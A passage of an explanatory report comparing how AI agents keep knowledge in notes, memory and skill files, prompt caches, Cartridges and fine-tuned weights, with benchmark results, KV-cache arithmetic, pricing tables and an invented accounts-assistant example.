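The last series is closest to office work. An agent uses copies of web applications such as Gmail, and each step depends on earlier ones. For example, it creates a label, renames it, and then applies the renamed label to an email. A chain succeeds only if every step is correct, and a program checks the application itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

Both text and weight updates raised success rates. A playbook built by ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model failed every chain of three or more steps before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on recordings of successful attempts, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. It also completed 60.0% of single steps, more than the larger model did with or without the playbook.

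These figures can't show which method is better, because the two used different models and different amounts of experience. The playbook came from about 25 to 30 chains, while the fine-tuned model had 1,360 successful recordings for three-step chains alone. Those recordings came from the 32-billion-weight model, so the fine-tuned model was copying a stronger agent instead of learning from its own work. The researchers also held back no chains for testing the playbook, so some of its improvement may come from having seen the same chains before.

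The other three series have a related weakness. The weight-updating methods trained for only about 16 steps per stage, which may explain why plain fine-tuning achieved so little. But an 8-billion-weight model without reasoning is probably poor at using a prompt, as the smaller Llama model was with Kalamang, so the choice of model favours training. The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of the situations they tested, but warn that larger models or reasoning could change the results.

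*ContinualSkillBench*, which gives agents 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, supports that warning. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely with the model and the field. For the accounts assistant, a useful comparison would use one strong model and one set of past disputes. The model would be given a playbook written from those disputes, a copy of it would be fine-tuned on them, and both would be tested on disputes that neither had seen.

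## Notes, memory files and skill files in working systems

Many firms already use AI agents that rely on notes and skill files. Most published evidence about these agents comes from programming and a few very long video games.

### What the products store

The simplest device is the project instruction file, which people write and the agent reads at the start of every session. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, and agents from several companies use a shared format named AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found one or both in 6,006 of 22,854 popular code repositories (26.3%). Anthropic suggests adding a line when the model repeats a mistake. It also suggests keeping the file under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less well.

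Claude Code also writes notes for itself on four subjects: the user's role and preferences; the user's corrections; decisions and deadlines that the model couldn't work out from the project's files; and where to find information kept elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex writes its notes later, in the background, after a conversation has been idle for a while. In May 2026 this feature was off by default, and OpenAI told teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md instead.

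GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has the most careful design of the three. When it stores a fact about a repository, it also records which lines of code support the fact, and it rechecks those lines before using the fact. To test this, GitHub (2026) planted false facts that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. In every case the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the entry. This check needs code to compare facts against, so it would not work in an accounts department. GitHub also deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days.

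Notes accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries, so they need tidying. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that does this, currently available as a research preview. A model reads a store of notes and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. But the latest value is not always right, as with the sales forecasts in Continual Learning Bench.

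### One lesson, a week later

Suppose the accounts assistant runs on Claude Code. On Monday a clerk tells it that the firm usually sends Pellam Freight's orders in two shipments, so it should look for a second delivery record before crediting a short delivery. The next Monday, Pellam Freight complains of a short delivery. The lesson can go missing at six points:

1. **Saving.** The model decides what is worth keeping, and it doesn't save something every session. It skips anything it could work out from the files, and it may think the delivery records make the two shipments obvious. If the software compacts the conversation first, the summary may leave the correction out.
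2. **Wording.** "Look for a second shipment" is the lesson. "Pellam Freight's complaints are usually wrong" is a different rule that the model could draw from the same conversation.
3. **Indexing.** The detail goes into a file of its own, with one line in the index. If the index outgrows the part that loads each session, the software tells the model to shorten it, and the model may merge or drop that line.
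4. **Location.** The notes stay on one machine. A session on another clerk's computer or in the cloud starts without them, and so do most sub-agents.
5. **Opening.** The next Monday, the model has to connect the new complaint with the line in the index and open the detailed file.
6. **Following.** The software doesn't enforce notes. If another file says to credit short deliveries the same day, the model may follow either one. The firm may also have changed its shipping in the meantime, and the note's timestamp shows only how old it is.

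If each of the six steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson affects the second dispute 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. The 95% is invented, but the success rates do multiply. The clerk can avoid most of the steps by putting the sentence in the project instruction file, which loads in full every session and again after compaction. This requires a person's attention, and the file has room for only a limited number of sentences.

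### What skill files add

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of longer written procedures on 87 realistic tasks, most of which would take a specialist over an hour. Experts wrote skill files that explain how to do each class of task without giving the answer. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task, with and without the files, and a program checked each result. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

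With three of the combinations, they also asked the model to write its own skill files before it attempted the task:

| Agent | No skill files | Expert-written | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The models did worse with their own files than with none, though in an earlier version of the benchmark the loss was only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues found that the models often never opened the files they had written, used effort on writing them that they needed for the task, or wrote confident mistakes. So a model can't write a good manual for a job it hasn't done. The result is much weaker evidence about notes that a model writes after a month of corrected disputes, because these models had no experience to write down.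 GEPA's prompts, which a model wrote after seeing its own failures, did help.

The measured gain from expert files is probably larger than a firm should expect, because Li and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and installed the right files in advance for each remaining task. The gain was smaller in office work (12.6 points) than in natural science (28.8). On finance tasks, agents with skill files still failed two-thirds of the time. The files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do.

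Compact skill files added 19.0 points and standard-length ones added 21.5, while comprehensive ones added 0.7. Tasks with four or more skill files gained about half as much as tasks with two or three. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the difference, but the results agree with Anthropic's advice to keep instructions short.

### Instruction files in code repositories

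Instruction files have a weaker record than skill files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents running late-2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects without instruction files and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written them. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file, with a file generated by its own model and, on the second set, with the developers' file.

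Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. Cost rose by more than chance would explain, by 20% and 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with developers' files.

The agents did use the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. The project overview that most of the files contained didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner, because they could already find their way around without it.

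The study scored only whether the finished code passed its tests, so a file that made an agent follow the team's naming rules would get no credit, even if the team cared about those rules. GitHub's trial of its memory feature came closer to measuring such benefits. Developers accepted 90% of the changes Copilot proposed with memory and 83% without. GitHub was testing its own product, and Copilot's notes differ from an instruction file because agents learn them while working and check them. Still, a trial with real users is good evidence that notes can help in ways that tests miss.

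Later studies of instruction files have reached different results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) lists one that found better task success, one that found shorter running times and less output, and one that found no measurable difference in correctness. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) objects that a study reporting efficiency gains did not control for how the file's contents reached the agent. The average effect on success is probably small for well-known programming languages, where the model has already learned most of what the file contains.

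Files also don't enforce rules reliably. In one experiment that *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites, agents complied 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88.3% of the time when software turned the same rules into automatic checks. A firm that must never issue a credit above $5,000 without approval should therefore build the limit into its payment system.

### Claude's notes on Pokémon

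The longest public records of an AI depending on its own notes come from ClaudePlaysPokemon, a project run by David Hershey of Anthropic in which Claude models play Pokémon Red with fairly simple supporting software. A run takes tens of thousands of steps or more, far too many to fit in a context window, so the model has to write down whatever it will need later.

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the early part of a run that began in late 2025. Earlier models had written many notes but rarely read them. Opus 4.5 read its notes, and once it had written down how to get through an area, it could do so again. The post compares the model to a person with amnesia who keeps track of life in a notebook. According to the post, one false statement in the notes could set the model back for days.

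Opus 4.5's notes continued to both help and hurt it. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, it left behind an item it would need for the last stage of the game, but later used its notes to get back there quickly. In a mansion full of switches and barriers, it kept writing mistakes into its notes and spent 112,000 steps there. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reports that at 230,000 steps it had all eight badges but was stuck on the boulder puzzles in the last cave because it couldn't see the switches that the boulders had to cover.

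Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps and was stuck there for months. One viewer recalled that it had written a note on what a switch looked like, and that the note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Another viewer said its notes on the boulder puzzles were good enough to solve each one several times.

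The runs can't show that better notes won the game, because Opus 4.7 could also see the switches, which *A year late* considers the decisive improvement. Hershey had also changed the software to let the model zoom in, store screenshots and press more buttons per step. The model was lucky, too. It threw away an item that earlier models had used to leave caves when they got stuck, and leaving reset the puzzles. Nobody seems to have run the older models on the new software, since full runs are slow and expensive.

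The models had also read guides to the game in training, so some of their notes may be recalled from training rather than learned by playing. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 finished a later game, Pokémon FireRed, using only screenshots and its notes. Hu built a similar setup in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, and the model won its first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu reports that the model wrote down an item called Oak's Parcel, which the game didn't show until 141 turns later, in an entry that an observer would have taken for something it had learned by playing.

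Measuring what the notes contribute would require running one model on the same software several times with its notes and several times without. Hu came closer to this in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* by changing the rule for notes and comparing one run under each rule, but luck could still account for a difference.

### Whether a growing library keeps helping

A firm that writes a skill file for every recurring job might have hundreds after a few years. Ideally, these files would build on each other. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) shows this in the game Minecraft, with an agent that stores working programs and combines them into longer ones. To get obsidian, a hard rock, it runs a single program that makes a bucket, pours water on lava and mines the result with a diamond pickaxe, reusing programs it had written earlier. It kept unlocking harder items with fewer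 attempts than competing agents. But Minecraft's rules don't change and the agent can see at once whether a program worked, unlike in work such as handling disputed invoices.

A larger library also makes it harder for a model to pick the right file. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested the 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which chose correctly over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills and about 20% of the time with 200. Newer models do better, but by varying amounts. In *SkillCoach* (2026), selection began to worsen at about 26 irrelevant skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 194 for another model. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found a drop at 10, then little change. In most of the failures, the model used no skill at all.

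Installing a skill doesn't guarantee that the model can use it, because the software may limit the space for skill descriptions. Each skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens, according to Anthropic, and claudefa.st's *Skill listing budget* reports that one version of Claude Code limited the whole list to 1% of the context window. That is enough for about 20 skills in a window of 200,000 tokens and 100 in a window of a million. Beyond the limit, the software drops descriptions. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley reports finding by accident that five of 84 installed skills had lost their descriptions, so the model could never choose them.

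Developers can raise the limit, delete unused skills or sort the library into categories so that the model chooses a category first and then a skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds that sorting and better search delay failure until libraries are larger, but that no common test yet compares the methods. The gains in *SkillsBench* don't resolve this either. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), nearly all the evidence for skill files comes from tests in which somebody picked the right file and the agent had no memory of earlier work.

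Stale entries are a worse problem than missed ones, because an agent that overlooks a skill does roughly as well as it would without one, but an agent that follows an outdated skill may do worse. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices, until the researchers added a one-sentence fix. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) found that a stale skill often produces no error message, so nothing prompts anyone to repair it.

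The details that make a skill valuable to one firm are also the most likely to go out of date. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that the parts of a skill tied to its local setting, such as file paths and versions, were the most likely to change. In the accounts assistant's skill, those would be the approval limits, the account managers' names and the layout of the order system. A general guide to judging disputes would last longer, but the model needs it less. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), skill authors on GitHub revise their files often, but mostly to refine or extend them, and methods for verifying them remain underdeveloped.

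As an invented example, suppose 10 skills cover 20% of an assistant's tasks and it picks the right one 95% of the time, while 100 skills cover 70% and it picks the right one 75% of the time. The assistant then uses the right skill on 19% of tasks with the small library and 52.5% with the large one, so the large library is more useful despite the extra selection errors. Some skills may also be stale. If a stale skill does as much harm as a current one does good, and 10% of the small library and 30% of the large one are stale, the net benefit falls to 19 × (0.9 − 0.1) = about 15 for the small library and 52.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 21 for the large one. If half the large library were stale, its net benefit would be zero.

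## What it costs to carry knowledge in context and in weights

A memory file costs almost nothing to store on disk. At about four characters per token, a million tokens of notes take up about four megabytes. The expense comes when a model reads the file, because the model turns each token into a much larger set of numbers and keeps them in fast memory until it finishes the reply. A weight update avoids that reading, but a firm has to pay for the update in advance and again when the material changes.

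### The size of the KV cache

When a transformer reads a token, every layer computes a key and a value for it. Later tokens use the key to work out how much attention to give this token, and the value is what they then take from it. (In the line-fitting example, the x of each example served as its key.) Both depend only on the text up to that token, so adding more text afterwards doesn't change them. The software therefore stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again for every word the model writes. The size of the cache per token is

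2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value. A head is one of several attention operations that a layer runs side by side, and the head dimension is the length of each key. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

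Four bytes of text become 328 kilobytes of cache. A million tokens take 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB of the weights themselves. (For 128,000 tokens the formula gives 42 GB. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, give 84 GB for the same model, which looks like a doubling error.)

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. On Llama 3's figures, a window of 15 million tokens, enough for 500 days of selected office text, would fill 61 of these chips for a single user. The 100 million words that Amodei mentioned would fill about 550, so on these figures the difficulty he named, running such a model for customers, is large.

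The weights store far less per token than the KV cache. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and its 140 GB of weights hold 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.075 bits per training token. The KV cache uses 2.6 million bits per token, 35 million times as many. Patel put this comparison to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy thought that models keep only a hazy impression of what they read in training.

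The ratio compares storage, and it overstates the difference in knowledge because a model can recompute the whole cache from the original text. But 0.075 bits per token is far too little to store typical text word for word, so training mainly keeps what recurs across many texts. A fact such as a customer's credit limit may appear only once in a firm's files, which helps explain why researchers who train facts into weights first write out each fact in hundreds or thousands of ways.

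Several techniques shrink the cache. In Llama 3 70B, 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Without this sharing, the cache for a million tokens would take 2.6 terabytes. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would also halve the cache, with some loss of precision. Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which the heads rebuild their keys and values. Each layer of Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token, so a compressed list of 512 would cut the cache to a quarter.

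Linear attention goes furthest, replacing the growing cache with a store of fixed size. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, such designs do worse than ordinary attention on tasks that depend on recalling details. Karpathy expected models with very long contexts to use sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only part of the cache. He told Patel that DeepSeek V3.2 already did. The companies behind the strongest closed models rarely publish such details, so Llama's figures are only a rough guide to what Claude Fable 5.2 needs.

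### Reading, storing and generating

A long context takes computation to read, occupies memory for as long as the cache exists, and adds computation for every token the model then writes.

To write one token, the chip has to read all the weights and, with ordinary attention, the user's whole cache. Providers serve many users in one batch, so that one read of the weights covers all of them. If 100 people share a copy of Llama 3 70B, each person's share of that read is 1.4 GB per token. Each conversation has its own cache, though, so a user with a million tokens of context adds the full 328 GB per token.

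Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the effect on an H100 running the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Raising each user's context from 1,000 tokens to 120,000 cut the chip's peak output 77-fold. The formula explains most of this drop. The model's cache takes 131,072 bytes per token and its weights take 16 GB, which leaves 64 GB for caches. That is enough for almost 500 users with 1,000 tokens each but only four with 120,000.

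### Prompt caching and list prices

With prompt caching, a provider can avoid the first reading by keeping the KV cache after a request ends and reusing it for the next request that starts with the same text. The match has to begin at the first token because every key and value depends on the text before it. If the firm changes a line on page 1 of its handbook, the model has to reread everything after that line, so material that changes often belongs at the end of the prompt.

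According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, writing a text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts five minutes and twice the normal price if it lasts an hour. Reading from the cache usually costs a tenth of the normal price, and less on newer models. The table gives rates from Anthropic's *Claude Platform* in late November 2026 and from OpenAI's *Flagship models* in October, before GPT-6.2. All are long-prompt rates in dollars per million tokens, and those for Claude assume a five-minute cache.

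| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output | One cached use of 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | $0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 2.50 | $0.025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.00 | 25.00 | 2.00 | 75.00 | $1.00 |
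| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 15.00 | $0.10 |

Without caching, one use of the same text would cost $4 on Fable 5.2 and $10 on Astra.

Providers price long prompts differently. Once a GPT-6 Astra prompt passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half for the whole request. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one on most of its current models, but Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

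Google charges separately for cache storage. In October, storage for its third-generation Pro model cost $4.50 per million tokens per hour. Keeping a 500,000-token text cached would therefore cost $2.25 an hour, or $18 for eight hours, excluding queries. At Llama 3 70B's cache size, the same text would fill about two H100s, which would cost $6 an hour at an assumed rent of $3 each. Either Gemini's cache is smaller than Llama's, or Google moves idle caches to cheaper memory, or both.

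### A break-even calculation for 500,000 tokens

Suppose the accounts department's handbook, customer files and dispute records come to 500,000 tokens, and the assistant needs something from them N times a day. It could carry the whole text in its context, retrieve a few passages each time, or use an adapter that the firm has trained on the text. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The firm uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 at list price. The question and the answer cost the same under every method, so they drop out.
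- To carry the whole text, the firm writes it to the one-hour cache each morning for $2.00, and questions come often enough to keep the cache alive. Each later use costs $0.05.
- Retrieval adds 10,000 tokens of passages at the full input price, or $0.02, plus $0.0025 for the search, which is OpenAI's rate for its file search tool.
- Each version of the adapter costs $320. Of this, $120 pays for Sonnet to read 20 million tokens of source text and write 20 million tokens of practice questions and answers, at Anthropic's half-price rate for work that can wait. Training takes one hour at $100, OpenAI's rate for its small model o4-mini. Testing costs another $100.
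- Running the adapter adds nothing to the price of a question.

The last two assumptions are hypothetical for Sonnet, since Anthropic's price list includes no fine-tuning. The daily costs are then

whole text = 2.00 + 0.05 × (N − 1)
retrieval = 0.0225 × N
adapter = 320 ÷ working days between retrainings

| Uses a day | Whole text | Retrieval | Adapter, retrained monthly | Adapter, retrained weekly | Adapter, retrained daily |
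|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.45 | $0.23 | $16 | $64 | $320 |
| 100 | $6.95 | $2.25 | $16 | $64 | $320 |
| 1,000 | $51.95 | $22.50 | $16 | $64 | $320 |
| 10,000 | $501.95 | $225.00 | $16 | $64 | $320 |

Whether to train depends mainly on how often the assistant uses the text before it changes. An adapter becomes cheaper than retrieval once a single version has served about 14,200 uses (320 ÷ 0.0225), and cheaper than carrying the whole text after about 6,400. At 100 uses a day, the department would need about seven months to reach 14,200, and its customer files would be out of date long before then. A bank with 10,000 uses a day would reach it on the second day. Halving the $320 would only halve these thresholds, whereas the time between changes could be anything from a day to a year. The firm could also train on a dispute policy that rarely changes and keep the price list in text.

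The choice between carrying the text and retrieving from it depends on how much a search returns and how often questions come. Sonnet's cache reads cost a twentieth of its input price, so reading all 500,000 tokens from the cache costs as much as reading 25,000 fresh ones. A search that returns more than that saves nothing. On Fable 5.2, the limit is only 12,500 tokens. Carrying everything is therefore less expensive than it sounds when the assistant answers one question at a time and the questions keep coming. If they come more than an hour apart, the cache expires and each use costs $1.00.

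Agents change the comparison because each step of a task is a separate request, so the model reads the context again every time. Over 30 steps, carrying the whole text costs $1.50 per task. With retrieval, the 10,000 tokens go into the cache at the first step and cost a tenth of a cent at each later step, about $0.06 in total. An adapter would cost less than carrying the whole text after about 210 tasks, but it would need more than 5,600 to cost less than a single retrieval per task.

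This comparison assumes that the methods answer equally well, which is unlikely. Accuracy falls in long contexts, searches miss passages, and training tends to lose exact figures. If a wrong answer takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour, it costs $6.67, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is worth almost seven cents a use. That is more than either the cached text or the retrieved passages cost in the example, but more than the two combined only at the cheapest settings. For a department this size, the firm should probably choose the method that answers best and ignore the token prices.

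### Cartridges

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a small cache to stand in for a long document. Processing a document normally produces a key and a value for every token, but their cache is the size of a short prompt (128 to 8,192 tokens). They train the numbers in the cache and leave the model's weights unchanged. They call this a Cartridge. It is a form of prefix-tuning, so the limits that Petrov and colleagues proved for prefixes apply to it.

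Training the cache simply to predict the document's next word worked too well. The model could recite the document using a cache 107 times smaller than normal, but it could do little else with it. The researchers replaced this with a procedure they call self-study:

1. Take a chunk of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long.
2. Give the model the chunk and one of five kinds of general request, such as to ask a question, write a summary or suggest a use for the information.
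3. Have a second copy of the model, also with the chunk in its context, reply.
4. Train the Cartridge so that the model, without the chunk, assigns the same probabilities to each next word as the copy that has it.

On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of having the text in context with 38.6 times less memory on average, and raised peak throughput 26.4-fold. The memory saving was about tenfold for questions about patients' medical records and up to a hundredfold for questions about scientific papers. In a blog post about the same work, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora (2025) report that a 0.96 GB Cartridge answered 55.1% of the medical questions correctly, slightly better than the full records in context. A 52 MB Cartridge answered 47.7% correctly, against 43.0% for a leading compression method that used 6.77 GB.

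Cartridges can also be trained on documents longer than the model's context window. The 8-billion-weight Llama model has a window of 128,000 tokens, but the researchers trained a Cartridge on a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook by splitting it into chunks. With this Cartridge, the model scored 36.1 on translation, while Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights, scored 36.3 with the whole textbook in its context. The researchers trained separate Cartridges on the annual reports of Pepsi and AMD, and when they placed the two side by side, the model could answer questions that needed both.

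With the same training, a Cartridge beat an adapter of equal size by 4.5 points on the Kalamang test. Larger adapters also damaged unrelated knowledge, lowering the score on a general test from 54.7 to 45.3, while the largest Cartridges lowered it only to 54.3. This may be because an adapter changes how the model processes everything, while a Cartridge only adds something for the model to attend to.

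Making a Cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or four chip-hours, with code that the researchers call unoptimised. According to the blog post, one H100 produces about 130 tokens a second when every user has 128,000 tokens in context. At that rate a 500-token answer takes 3.8 seconds of the chip's time, and with a Cartridge, at 26.4 times the speed, it takes 0.15 seconds. The time saved makes up for the four chip-hours after about 3,900 answers. Because a Cartridge needs retraining when the document changes, it must serve that many answers before the next change. The accounts department failed to meet the same condition for an adapter.

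The tests used models with 3 and 8 billion weights, which are poor at using long prompts, so matching their performance with the text in context is easier than matching Fable 5.2's. A firm also can't train a Cartridge for a model like Fable, because training one requires access to the model's internals, which Anthropic doesn't sell.

### Preparing, testing and replacing trained versions

The training run often costs less than the preparation and testing that a weight update requires. In the calculation, it accounts for less than a third of the $320, and the rest goes to writing practice material and testing the result. A careful firm would spend much more on testing, because an update can harm performance on subjects that the training never touched. Without tests on those subjects, the drop from 54.7 to 45.3 in the adapter experiment would go unnoticed. A new line in a memory file can also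 mislead the assistant, but the firm can delete it in a minute. Some researchers are trying to reduce the preparation by having a network produce an adapter directly from a document.

Adapters also expire with their base model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, and every fine-tuned version will stop working the same day. A firm that moves to a new model has to train, test and pay again, but it can reuse its notes unchanged. It would have to rebuild its prompt cache, because Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each model, but doing so for the 500,000-token text costs between one and two dollars on Sonnet.

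Firms also have fewer places to buy fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned o4-mini currently costs $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for short prompts to the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol. The assumption that an adapter adds nothing to the price of a question therefore favored fine-tuning. The closure is weak evidence that few customers found fine-tuning worth the money, since OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

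### Many customers' weights on shared hardware

A firm could run an open model and its adapter on its own machine instead. Llama 3 70B needs at least two H100s. Running them around the clock at $3 an hour each would cost $144 a day, as much as 6,400 uses of retrieval. Few accounts departments could keep such a machine busy, so a provider has to be able to serve many customers' trained versions on the same chips.

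This is hard if every customer has a full set of changed weights. Each set takes 140 GB, and the provider can no longer put different customers in one batch, because they don't need the same weights. Adapters avoid most of the problem. For an input x, a layer with an adapter computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The chip can compute Wx for the whole batch in one operation and then add each customer's small B(Ax) separately. An adapter with 1/256 as many numbers as the weights, the ratio in the earlier example, takes 0.55 GB for Llama 3 70B, about as much as the KV cache for 1,700 tokens. The table shows how much memory the chip must read for each token it generates for one user, assuming a batch of 100 users wherever they can share the weights.

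| Where the customer's knowledge is | Memory read per token written |
|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens in context | 165 GB |
| The customer's own full set of weights | 140 GB |
| 10,000 retrieved tokens in context | 4.7 GB |
| An adapter on shared weights | 1.9 GB |

On this measure, an adapter costs the provider less than even a modest amount of retrieved text. But Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that serving many adapters efficiently needs custom infrastructure, while existing servers already handle a separate KV cache for each user and can load a Cartridge like any other cache.

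Karpathy suggested to Patel that each person might eventually have a small network, perhaps a LoRA adapter, into which the model would condense what it had learned. A million adapters at 0.55 GB each would take 550 terabytes, a modest amount of disk space for a large provider, but the provider would then have a million slightly different models to test.

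## Experiments that move knowledge from context into weights

Karpathy's small personal network, into which a model would condense what it has learned, is an example of a middle position between storing knowledge only in text and storing it only in weights. Under this approach, the accounts assistant would write a note on Monday about Pellam Freight's two shipments. Weeks later, the firm would train the lasting part of the assistant's notes into an adapter, a step researchers call consolidation.

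### Fast learning in text, slow learning in weights

Dorovatas and colleagues, who compared the strengths of text and weights, have proposed a design based on the middle position. The proposal came out of a seminar on continual learning at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and the 24 researchers presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

The design has a core model with general skills, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory that persists after the task ends. While working, the system stores its experience and retrieves it when needed, and the core weights stay fixed. In occasional quiet periods, it replays what it has stored, trains the useful part into the core model, and compresses or deletes some of the rest. The training should teach general lessons, so the core model does not have to memorise the whole store.

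They point to weaknesses in both stored text and frequent weight updates, and they also argue that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. That last claim is harder to accept now that GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, although a firm's work can change over years. The proposal leaves open how a system should decide what to consolidate and when.

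Engram, the start-up that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, is trying to sell something like this. Its founders told Sequoia Capital that they train a separate adapter for each team on its documents and conversations with AI agents, and that they work with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. They expect notes and tools to remain useful. Biderman compares notes to a person's sticky notes, which are worth keeping, but says people also return to work the next day with a new intuition about where to look. Lin argues that facts and skills can't be fully separated, because a model that has to look up every basic fact can't get far in its thinking.

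Biderman expects each person to generate tens of millions of tokens a day before long, enough to fill a million-token window many times over. He also says that training can cut token use a hundredfold, and that a trained model might need only 100 tokens to answer a question that would take the best models 100,000. But reading 100,000 tokens with Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 cents, or one cent if they are cached, so the saving matters mainly at very high volume.

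Lin's best argument is that training gives better results. If an AI lab had a week to prepare for a mathematics olympiad, he says, it would train on the textbooks instead of building a catalogue of them. He is probably right about mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But he concedes that in most workplaces it is hard to say what makes a result good. That would also make it hard for a firm to choose what to train on.

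### Context distillation

Most attempts at consolidation use some form of context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. For the customer file that names Corvane as Pellam Freight's parent company, the steps are:

1. A model reads the file and writes questions about it, such as how long Pellam Freight has to pay.
2. One copy of the assistant's model, the teacher, answers with the file in its prompt. It might give "60 days" a probability of 90% and "30 days" 10%.
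3. Another copy, the student, gets the same question without the file. From general knowledge, it might give "60 days" 5% and "30 days" 95%.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights, or an adapter, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The process then repeats over many questions.

The usual measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's:

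before training: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.38
after the student reaches 80% and 20%: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.04

Self-study, the procedure used to train Cartridges, is a form of context distillation. The teacher has the file in its prompt, and the student trains on the teacher's answers. Those answers can state a relationship in either direction or combine the ownership with the payment terms. Training on the raw file would teach only the file's own wording, so the student would be subject to the reversal curse.

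A student model that matches its teacher perfectly can, at best, do what the teacher did with the document in context. Distilling a document can therefore save reading time and space in the context window, but it is unlikely to produce new abilities. The exception is when the teacher is given information that won't be available when the student is used, such as the solution to a practice problem.

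### Self-distillation fine-tuning

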